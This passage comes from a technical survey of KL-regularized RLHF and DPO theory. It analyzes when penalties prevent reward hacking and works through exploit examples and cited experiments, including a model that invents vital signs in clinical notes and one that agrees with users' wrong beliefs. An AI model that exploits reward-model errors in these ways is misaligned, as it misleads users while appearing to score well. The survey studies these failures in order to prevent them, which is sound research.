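*SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to preference labels that are corrupted or have noise added for privacy, and keeps the linear term in φ as the source of pessimism. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces an ensemble method called PEPO, which consistently beat both χPO and DPO+SFT in the paper's experiments. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply on every base model, while PEPO's levelled off when the ensemble was large enough.

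Those experiments mostly used responses from a policy other than the reference, and the paper notes that χPO and DPO+SFT lose their guarantees in that case. PEPO's lead narrowed when the responses did come from the reference policy. χPO loses its guarantee because the Cauchy–Schwarz step requires the reward to be accurate on the reference policy's responses. If the comparisons come from another model, distance from the reference no longer measures how much the reward can be trusted. This mismatch matters in practice because developers often train on public preference datasets containing responses from other models.

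## What does each guarantee say about reward hacking?

A small regularized gap guarantees that the learned policy's true reward is not much lower than the reference policy's. With a small reward gap, the guarantee is relative to the comparator instead, which may be much better than the reference policy or no better. Both guarantees depend on the reward model being accurate on the responses that training favors, and reward hacking happens when the model is inaccurate on those responses.

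### What counts as reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when the reward used in training correlates positively with the true reward over the base policy's behavior, but the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy, so that $J(\hat\pi) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Without the correlation condition, training on the true reward with its sign flipped would count as hacking.

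One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, which normally go together. Cars trained on the proxy learned to block the highway's on-ramps. This raised average speed because traffic on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

A milder failure is to train for too long but still end up with a better model than at the start. For example, suppose the reference policy earns a true reward of 0.5, and true reward climbs to 0.7 during training and then drops to 0.6. Under this definition, hacking begins only when true reward falls below 0.5.

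### The floor under a regularized guarantee

Because $J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the learned policy's regularized gap splits into three parts:

$$\text{regularized gap} = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{true reward lost}} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \underbrace{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)}_{\text{reference's own gap}}.$$

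The last two parts are never negative, so a regularized gap of at most ε implies $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \epsilon$. Hacking can therefore lower the true reward by at most ε relative to the reference policy. If the learned policy's regularized gap is no larger than the reference policy's, there is no hacking.

This argument works for any penalty that is zero at the reference policy and never negative, but the objective must contain the true reward. Raising the estimated reward minus the penalty does not guarantee the same lower bound on the true reward.

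A large regularized gap doesn't imply reward hacking. In the two-response example at β = 1, the policy that always gives the better response has a gap of 0.313. A policy that gives the better response only 35% of the time has the same gap, and this is reward hacking if the policy was trained on a proxy reward.

### What a reward-gap guarantee adds

If the reward gap to a comparator $\pi^\circ$ is at most ε, then $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^\circ) - \epsilon$. With the reference policy as the comparator, this is the same lower bound as before, and a better comparator raises it. If the comparator earns 0.2 more than the reference and ε is 0.05, the learned policy must beat the reference by at least 0.15. That rules out hacking and also limits the milder failure, because the learned policy's true reward can't be more than ε below the comparator's.

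A guarantee may still permit reward hacking if its comparator earns less reward than the reference policy, and it may be too weak to use if the comparator is excellent but the data barely cover its responses. Results that hold for all comparators at once, like the one for χPO, don't require choosing a single comparator. The reference policy is one of these comparators, and its coverage coefficient is 1, the best possible value, when the data come from it.

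### A rare exploit

Suppose nearly all of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with a true and estimated reward of 0.5. One response is an exploit with a reference probability of 0.0001, a true reward of 0, and an estimated reward of 1. The reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.01, so the model looks very accurate on typical responses.

Training multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, because its estimated reward is 0.5 higher than that of ordinary responses. The table gives the exact results when training finds the best policy for the estimated reward.

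| β | Exploit's probability after training | Estimated reward minus penalty | True reward lost | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.501 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.558 | 0.344 | 0.630 |
| 0.025 | over 99.99% | 0.770 | 0.500 | 0.730 |

Before training, the estimated reward minus the penalty is 0.500. It rises in every row, so a developer who watches only this number sees the largest improvement in the worst case. The regularized gap does register the failure. At β = 0.05, the gap of 0.63 consists of 0.34 in lost reward and 0.29 in penalty for moving away from the reference. (The reference's own gap is negligible here.)

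The exploit takes over quite suddenly. If its reference probability is $p$ and its estimated lead is $L$, its odds after training are $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{L/\beta}$. They reach even odds when

$$\beta = \frac{L}{\log((1-p)/p)} \approx \frac{L}{\log(1/p)},$$

which is 0.054 in the example. The formula compares a price with a gain: always giving the exploit costs $\beta\log(1/p)$ in KL penalty and gains $L$ in estimated reward. The threshold $1/(2\log n)$ in Huang and colleagues' four-response problem has the same form, with a lead of 1/2.

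Making the exploit ten thousand times rarer only halves the threshold, to 0.027. The formula also doesn't help a developer choose β in advance, because anyone who knew an exploit's probability and lead could correct the reward model instead.

Here a regularized guarantee would be stricter than a reward-gap guarantee of the same size, because it counts distance from the reference policy as well as lost reward. At β = 0.05, a regularized gap of at most 0.05 limits the exploit's probability to about 6.5%, while a reward gap of at most 0.05, measured against a policy that never gives the exploit, allows 10%.

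### Can correlation rule out an exploit?

The example is too simple to meet the first part of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The true and estimated rewards vary only because of the exploit, which has a higher estimated reward and a lower true reward than the other responses, so their correlation is −1. If half of the ordinary responses instead have a reward of 0.45 and half 0.55, under both the true and the estimated reward, the correlation under the reference policy is 0.98 and the example meets that part of the definition. At β = 0.05, the exploit's probability still reaches 59%, and true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.22.

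Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. Let $\hat J$ be the expected estimated reward, $c$ the correlation, and $\sigma^*$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the true and estimated rewards, with the last three taken over the reference policy's responses. In the one-step setting,

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma^*} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,(\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi} - 1)}\right),$$

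where $\mathcal{C}^{\hat\pi}$ is the learned policy's coverage coefficient. The first term in the bracket is the gain in estimated reward. The second is the largest part of that gain that could be spurious, given how far the policy has moved. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward has certainly improved.

In the modified example, the bound is close to exact. At β = 0.1, it guarantees an improvement of 0.0160, and the actual improvement is 0.0164. At β = 0.05, it allows a loss of 0.281, and the actual loss is 0.278.

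Using the bound requires knowing the correlation, however, and only the exploit keeps it below 1. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy has a 90% chance of not containing the exploit. When the exploit is absent, the measured correlation is exactly 1, the second term vanishes, and any gain in estimated reward wrongly appears to guarantee a gain in true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in an RLHF experiment in which a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, a clear case of hacking. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ², a small difference given that the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27. Both penalties prevented hacking at their best coefficients,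 but the researchers needed the true reward to find those coefficients.

KL penalties did less well in problems with many steps. In a simulator of insulin dosing, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The usual KL penalty compares how the learned and base policies choose actions in each state, and small changes in dose can keep that penalty low while steadily pushing the patient's glucose out of the healthy range. The best policy under this penalty scored −73.4 (in thousands), slightly below the base policy's −72.6. The score was −48.9 when the penalty instead used the KL divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the two policies reach. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward across all such problems. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because it treats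 the whole response as a single action, but they expect the problem to return when developers train agents over many turns or with tools.

### Where the protection ends

The floor holds for any policy with a small regularized gap, but the gap may not be small. The sample bounds described earlier guarantee a small gap only when the family of candidate rewards contains the true one and the data cover the responses the learned policy gives.

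The data can easily fail to cover a rare exploit. A sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy has a 37% chance of not containing it. Even if the exploit appears once, a single comparison may not reveal that it is worse than an ordinary response. Its true reward is only 0.5 lower, so under the Bradley–Terry model a person comparing the two picks the exploit 38% of the time.

If every reward function in the family overrates the exploit, more data won't help. This could happen if the reward model represents a fabricated answer and a genuine one with the same features. Hong and colleagues' floor on the regularized gap, $\zeta^2/\beta$, covers such cases. But if the best available function is wrong by ζ = 1 on the exploit, the floor at β = 0.05 is 20, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

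The theorems do not cover a third failure. They define the true reward as whatever generates people's preferences, so if people prefer a persuasive but false answer, that answer has a high true reward. The learned policy can then have a regularized gap of zero and still mislead its users.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, quantify the coverage problem for any given policy by extending the Cauchy–Schwarz step behind χPO to changes in the prompts. They show that the policy's estimated reward differs from its true reward by at most $s\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$, where $s$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution and $\mathcal{C}$ compares the prompts and responses in deployment with those used to train the reward model. They also show that $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ is at most the product of a factor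 for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy. So a reward model trained on one kind of question can fail on another even if the policy has hardly changed. The KL penalty is the same in the estimated and the true objective and cancels, so the bound applies equally to $J$ and $J_\beta$.

For the original exploit at β = 0.05, the coverage coefficient is about 4,730, and the bound allows the reward model to overrate the policy by up to 0.69, which matches the actual overrating. But a developer can't readily evaluate the bound. Tang and colleagues note that preference labels don't reveal $s$ directly, and a test sample without the exploit would suggest that $s$ is zero.

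The full bound has two more terms. The first is the error from estimating the objective on a limited number of prompts and responses, and it shrinks with more of either. The second is the error from clipping. Developers estimate the KL penalty from the logarithm of $\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ on sampled responses, and some clip that logarithm to between −τ and τ so that rare extreme values don't destabilize training. The clipping error doesn't shrink with more data.

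Clipping can increase reward hacking because it limits the penalty for an exploit. Always giving the exploit in the example adds 9.2 to the divergence without clipping, but only 5 with τ = 5. At β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the clipped objective gives the exploit 63% of the time, compared with 1.5% under the exact penalty. Tang and colleagues describe the choice of τ as a compromise between noise and this kind of error, and recommend clipping a smaller share of responses as the evaluation sample grows.

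### Errors with heavy tails

So far the reward model's error has been bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what a KL penalty can do when the error has no upper limit. The paper writes the estimated reward as the true reward plus an error, and the penalty's effect depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and light-tailed otherwise.

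If the estimated reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then some policies have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof moves a total probability of $a/t$ onto responses that score above $t$. This adds at least about $a$ to the average estimated reward, and the divergence is roughly

$$\frac{a}{t}\,\log\frac{a/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}.$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and $a = 10$. The divergence is about 0.15 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. With an exponential tail, the logarithm in the divergence grows in proportion to $t$ and the divergence stays near $a$, so a large gain always requires a large divergence.

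If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have much more true reward than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. No β prevents it, because the normalizing sum $Z$ for the estimated reward is infinite at every β and the penalized objective therefore has no maximum.

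"Catastrophic" is a strong word for what happens to true reward here. If the true reward is bounded, the policy's true reward approaches the reference policy's, even as its estimated reward grows without bound. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the limit is on the boundary of hacking. The policy's regularized gap, computed with the true reward, also approaches the reference policy's gap.

Kwa and colleagues don't predict that training will always lead to this outcome. They think that with a fixed β, the estimated reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a set value, because a policy can then keep raising its estimated reward by sacrificing ordinary quality to make rare exploits more extreme.

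Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward are much less harmful. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero, if the true reward has no upper limit. This happens because the weight $e^{(r^*+\delta)/\beta}$ splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. When their averages are finite, the error factor cancels, and the learned policy gets exactly as much true reward as the regularized optimum. Its regularized gap can still be large. For example, independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 produce a gap of 0.1 at β = 0.05 without reducing the true reward.

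This guarantee depends mostly on the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. The guarantee can fail even if the errors average zero at every level of true reward. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality, but those errors are so large that nearly all the highest-scoring responses are middling ones.

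Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. The smaller model's scores on random text were also close to normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random text were heavy-tailed.

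They then searched adversarially for text that Starling overrates. The best result was so improbable under the Llama model that outputting it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Doing so would improve the regularized objective only if β were below about 0.002. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse cases.

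*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the reward tail for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because *Best-of-Tails* uses scores between 0 and 1 and calls a tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense, and they point out that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Ordinary hacking can still occur, as it does in the exploit example, where all the rewards lie between 0 and 1.

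### Choosing which responses to label

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works out where a reward model's errors would do the most damage, so that a developer with only a few expert judgements can use them there. In the paper's setting, a cheap judge, such as another language model, scores responses. Experts label a small sample, and the developer uses those labels to correct the judge. Training then maximizes the corrected score minus a KL penalty.

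Their measure is the regularized gap under the true reward. If $q$ is the distribution from which the labeled responses come, and $\hat r$ is the corrected score, they prove that

$$\text{regularized gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\left(\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\right)\mathrm{Var}_q(r^* - \hat r),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that regularized training would produce from a blend of the two rewards, with weight $t$ on the true one. This is the quadratic rule from earlier with a coverage factor in front. In the exploit example at β = 0.05, labeling the reference policy's responses makes that factor about 6,900. Labeling a sample in which half of the responses are exploits reduces it to 2, and the first few labels would expose the error.

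Nobody knows the exploit in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues consider every reward within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each response, they take the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could give it, then rescale these probabilities to sum to one. This "envelope" distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. One can sample from it by training a policy on the uncorrected judge, drawing responses from that policy, and accepting those it rarely gives with higher probability.

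They also analyze a model in which $m$ bad responses have total probability $p$ under the reference policy and the judge overrates all of them. When the KL penalty is weak enough for the errors to matter, sampling responses to label from the envelope finds all the bad ones after about $m\log m$ draws. Sampling from the reference policy takes about $1/p$ times as many. No fixed distribution does substantially better than the envelope when the draws are independent.

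The first experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, which encouraged notes with invented vital signs. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for the expert, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the expert stand-in |
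|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from the reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The second row shows reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because training left the policy worse than it started. With envelope labels there was no hacking, but quality rose by only 0.007. This resembles a regularized guarantee, which protects the reference policy's level of quality but ensures little improvement beyond it.

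The second experiment used trivia questions on which the user states a wrong belief and the judge rewards agreement. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the trained policy exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before training and 37.7% after training on the uncorrected judge at β = 0.25. With 256 labels from the reference policy, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from the envelope it was 2.1%. Labeling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy.

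In both experiments, labeling responses from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge also worked, because that policy had already learned the exploit. The envelope has an advantage when the judge overrates several rare responses by different amounts, because the policy then concentrates on the most overrated one and its samples rarely include the others. However, sampling from the envelope can take a lot of computation. In a simulation with only five possible responses, the accept-or-reject method needed about 240,000 draws for each response it kept. The guarantee also requires both the true reward and the corrected score to lie within the chosen distance of the judge's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that one typically can't verify this.

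## How does the KL coefficient trade bias for caution?

A large β keeps the policy near the responses that the data cover well, but it also stops the policy from moving fully to better ones. The simplest account of this trade-off adds up two bounds from earlier. The reward gap is at most the regularized gap plus $\beta k$, where $k = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\circ\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the regularized gap is at most about $\sigma^2/\beta$ for a mean squared reward error of $\sigma^2$. Together,

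$$J(\pi^\circ) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \beta k + \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the limit on bias, and the second is the loss from errors in the reward. The bound is smallest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{k}$, where the derivative $k - \sigma^2/\beta^2$ is zero. The two terms are equal there, and the bound is $2\sigma\sqrt{k}$. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $k = 4$, the best β is 0.025 and the bound is 0.2. The best β is larger when the reward model is less accurate and smaller when the comparator is more distant. If $\sigma^2$ falls as $1/n$, the best β falls as $1/\sqrt n$, which is at the boundary between the fast and slow regimes.

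In practice, choosing too small a β can also do far more harm than the formula implies. Doubling or halving β from the value that minimizes the bound raises the bound by only 25%.

### When the error depends on β

However, $\sigma^2$ depends on β, because it is an average over the responses of a policy close to the learned one, and that policy changes with β. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL-regularized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, so the mean squared error can be up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as large as on the reference policy's responses. The bound for χPO has similar terms, $\beta\,\mathcal C^{\pi^\circ}$ and $s^2/\beta$, but one can safely choose β to minimize it because $s$ is measured on the reference policy's responses and doesn't change with β.

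Suppose instead that the estimated reward is wrong by at most $e$ on every response. Then the learner can set β to zero and pick the response with the highest estimated reward. The best response has an estimated reward at most $e$ below its true reward. The chosen response has an estimated reward at least as high, and its true reward is at most $e$ below that estimate. So the learner's true reward is at most $2e$ below that of the best possible policy, and a KL penalty could raise it by at most $2e$.

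With $e = 0.05$, a penalty can therefore raise the true reward by at most 0.1, and it can easily lower the true reward by more than that. In the earlier example where the best response had a reference probability of 1%, a β of 0.1 lowered the true reward by 0.23 even though the reward was known exactly.

A KL penalty therefore improves true reward substantially only when reward errors are small on typical responses and large on a few that the reference policy rarely gives. The exploit example is an extreme case, with a typical error of 0.01 and a largest error of 1.

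### A good response and an exploit

In the example so far, training offered no gain, so the safest choice was not to train. Suppose we add a good response with a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.8, which the reward model estimates correctly. The exploit keeps its reference probability of 0.0001, its true reward of 0 and its estimated reward of 1. All other responses have a reward of 0.5.

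| β | Good response | Exploit | KL from the reference | True reward | Lost to the penalty | Lost to reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.02% | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 92% | 2.6% | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 87% | 13% | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 56% | 44% | 4.7 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 8.7 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

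The last two columns split the learned policy's shortfall from 0.8, the reward for always giving the good response. "Lost to the penalty" is 0.8 minus the regularized optimum's reward, and "lost to reward error" is the regularized optimum's reward minus the learned policy's.

True reward peaks at 0.763, near β = 0.059. At larger values, the penalty keeps the policy on ordinary responses. The good response has a reward 0.3 higher than theirs but is nine times rarer under the reference policy, so it becomes as likely as they are only when β falls to 0.14. At smaller values, the policy shifts to the exploit. The exploit's estimated reward is 0.2 higher than the good response's, but it is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, so by the threshold formula for exploits it becomes more likely than the good response below β = 0.029. The useful range of β lies between these two thresholds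 and exists because the good response is much more common than the exploit under the reference policy. If both had a reference probability of 0.0001, every β would leave the policy worse than the reference.

True reward falls more steeply below β = 0.06 than above it. Raising β from 0.06 to 0.12 reduces true reward by about 0.09, while lowering β to 0.03 reduces it by 0.31.

Minimizing the simple bound gives a bad choice of β here. On the reference policy's responses, σ is 0.01, and a policy that always gives the good response has a KL divergence of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ from the reference policy. With these values, the bound is minimized at β = 0.0066, where it limits the loss to at most 0.03. But the policy learned at that β gives the exploit almost every time and loses 0.80.

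A regularized guarantee at a fixed β doesn't show where the peak is either. The regularized gaps for the six rows are 0.0001, 0.005, 0.024, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.89. The gap is smallest at β = 1, where training has achieved very little, because each gap compares the policy with the optimum for its own β and ignores the reward lost to the penalty. Adding $2.3\beta$ to each gap accounts for that loss, and the sum is smallest near β = 0.055, close to the true peak. But computing the gaps requires the true reward, and anyone who had that could train on it.

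Real training also has to use one β for many prompts, though the best β may differ widely between them. In Huang and colleagues' two-prompt problem, for example, no β works for DPO.

### The exact gain from training

How much reward does a given β allow a policy to gain? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact answer for a policy that fully maximizes the penalized objective. Let $r$ be the reward used in training and π the resulting policy. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π gives

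$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The average of the right-hand side is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ over the trained policy's responses and $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi) + \beta\log Z$ over the reference policy's. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

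The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the original two-response example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120, and their sum is the gain of 0.231. Earlier theory gave only an upper bound proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. That bound is exact when rewards follow a normal distribution.

If training uses an estimated reward, this formula gives the gain in estimated reward. For true reward, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same covariance identity as Shapira and colleagues. The gain in any quantity $r'$ is

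$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r',\; \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

The formula uses only averages over the reference policy's responses, so one can estimate the effect of any β before training. In the reported tests, about a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough, but small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring responses then dominate the average.

Even with a trusted judge supplying $r'$, this method probably wouldn't find the best β in advance, because a thousand reference responses are unlikely to include the exploit. If the sample misses it, estimated true reward would rise steadily toward 0.80 as β falls.

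The same identity gives the loss from reward error, in a form equivalent to the earlier covariance formula for the change in true reward. The error δ enters through the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. The loss itself can't exceed the range of the true reward, and in the table it levels off near 0.8. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially as β falls, which fits this factor and their upper bound but not the loss itself. The bound is also very loose. With rewards shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, it allows a loss of about 200 at β = 0.1, where the actual loss is 0.004.

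The paper gives a plausible explanation of how uneven errors arise. Suppose people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. These comparisons give no information about how helpful answers rank against refusals, so a reward model can fit every comparison perfectly and still overrate all the refusals by any amount.

If several reward models have independent errors with mean zero, averaging the models makes the expected loss from reward error fall as one over the square root of the number of models. But models trained from the same base or on the same data tend to share mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

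### How close training gets to the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compared best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the best reward any policy could achieve at each KL divergence. Best-of-N draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a simpler one that scores each response against others to the same prompt. They used a 7-billion-parameter model for the safety task and a 1-billion-parameter model for summarization. The table gives the largest reward gain in their hyperparameter sweeps, within the range of KL divergence for which they computed the best achievable reward.

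| Method | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

Best-of-N came within 2% of the limit on both tasks, but getting there at the high end took nearly 10,000 responses per prompt. The training methods reached between 55% and 77% of it. (The PPO figure for summarization comes from a run that the researchers considered too noisy for their main comparison.)

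These are gains in the reward model's score, and the experiments did not test for reward hacking. A method that gets closer to the limit raises the estimated reward more efficiently, which may or may not raise the true reward. The results do show that trained policies are some way from the exact optimum that most of the theory describes, so two runs with the same β can end up with quite different policies.

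### Is the penalty just early stopping?

The best-known measurements of the peak come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, used it to label comparisons, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, true reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed

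$$d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Across sizes of reward model they could hold $a$ fixed and let only $b$ vary. Larger proxies reached their peak later and declined more gently.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they did vary β, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference, and the penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy's score but not the true reward, so the proxy overstated the true reward by more. Gao and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping and warned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

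The equivalence is exact in an idealized setting. Suppose each step of training without a penalty multiplies every response's probability by $e^{h\hat r}$ for a small $h$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{th\hat r}$, which is the optimum for $\beta = 1/(th)$. Unpenalized training would then pass through all the rows of the three-response table in order, so choosing when to stop would be the same as choosing β.

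Later work has supported the shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't prevent the decline in win rate.

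There is less support for the claim that a KL penalty is only a form of early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to follow instructions, using GPT-4.1 nano both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They stopped every run early. The win rates were 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% without a penalty, and 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty. The search over β gave the penalized runs an advantage, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

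### Reference resets

The same paper has a more striking result about a method that should be equivalent to lowering β. In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps, then continues training. If each period of training reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ periods is

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}\,e^{\hat r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{k\hat r/\beta},$$

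which is the optimum for a single run with coefficient $\beta/k$. On paper, resets do nothing that a smaller β would not.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the true reward. The table shows how often that model scored the trained policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

| Model | Tuned fixed β | With resets |
|---|---|---|
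| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets did clearly better in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. For Pythia 1B, the researchers compared resets at β = 0.3 with a single run at β = 0.06, which the algebra predicts should match after five periods. By then the two had similar estimated rewards, but the run with resets had much more true reward. Lowering β on a schedule of $\beta/k$ with the original reference helped somewhat, but less than resets did.

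Their explanation depends on the path training takes. Late in each period, after the estimated reward had levelled off, the gradient of the training objective kept shrinking and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. They argue that reward hacking tends to occur at sharp peaks, where a tiny change in a response changes its score a lot. If true reward varies smoothly between similar responses, such a peak must be an error, and training that settles in flat regions avoids it. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have, so for language models the support comes from the experiments.

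Ackermann and colleagues also penalized the size of the gradient directly, with no KL term. On the instruction-following task, this gave the highest win rates in the main comparison at all three model sizes: 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. Resets did about as well on that task as an ordinary KL penalty. When they repeated the procedure with other reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, resets did slightly better than the KL penalty with the most accurate reward model. A reward model can also be wrong in regions where the reward is flat. If it overrates every confident answer by the same amount, there is no sharp peak to avoid, and they acknowledge that their method could then make hacking worse.

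This is all consistent with the formulas for exact optima, but it means that the true reward a real training run reaches depends on more than β. A theorem about the exact maximizer therefore can't establish which β is best for an approximate one.

### The same β in different code

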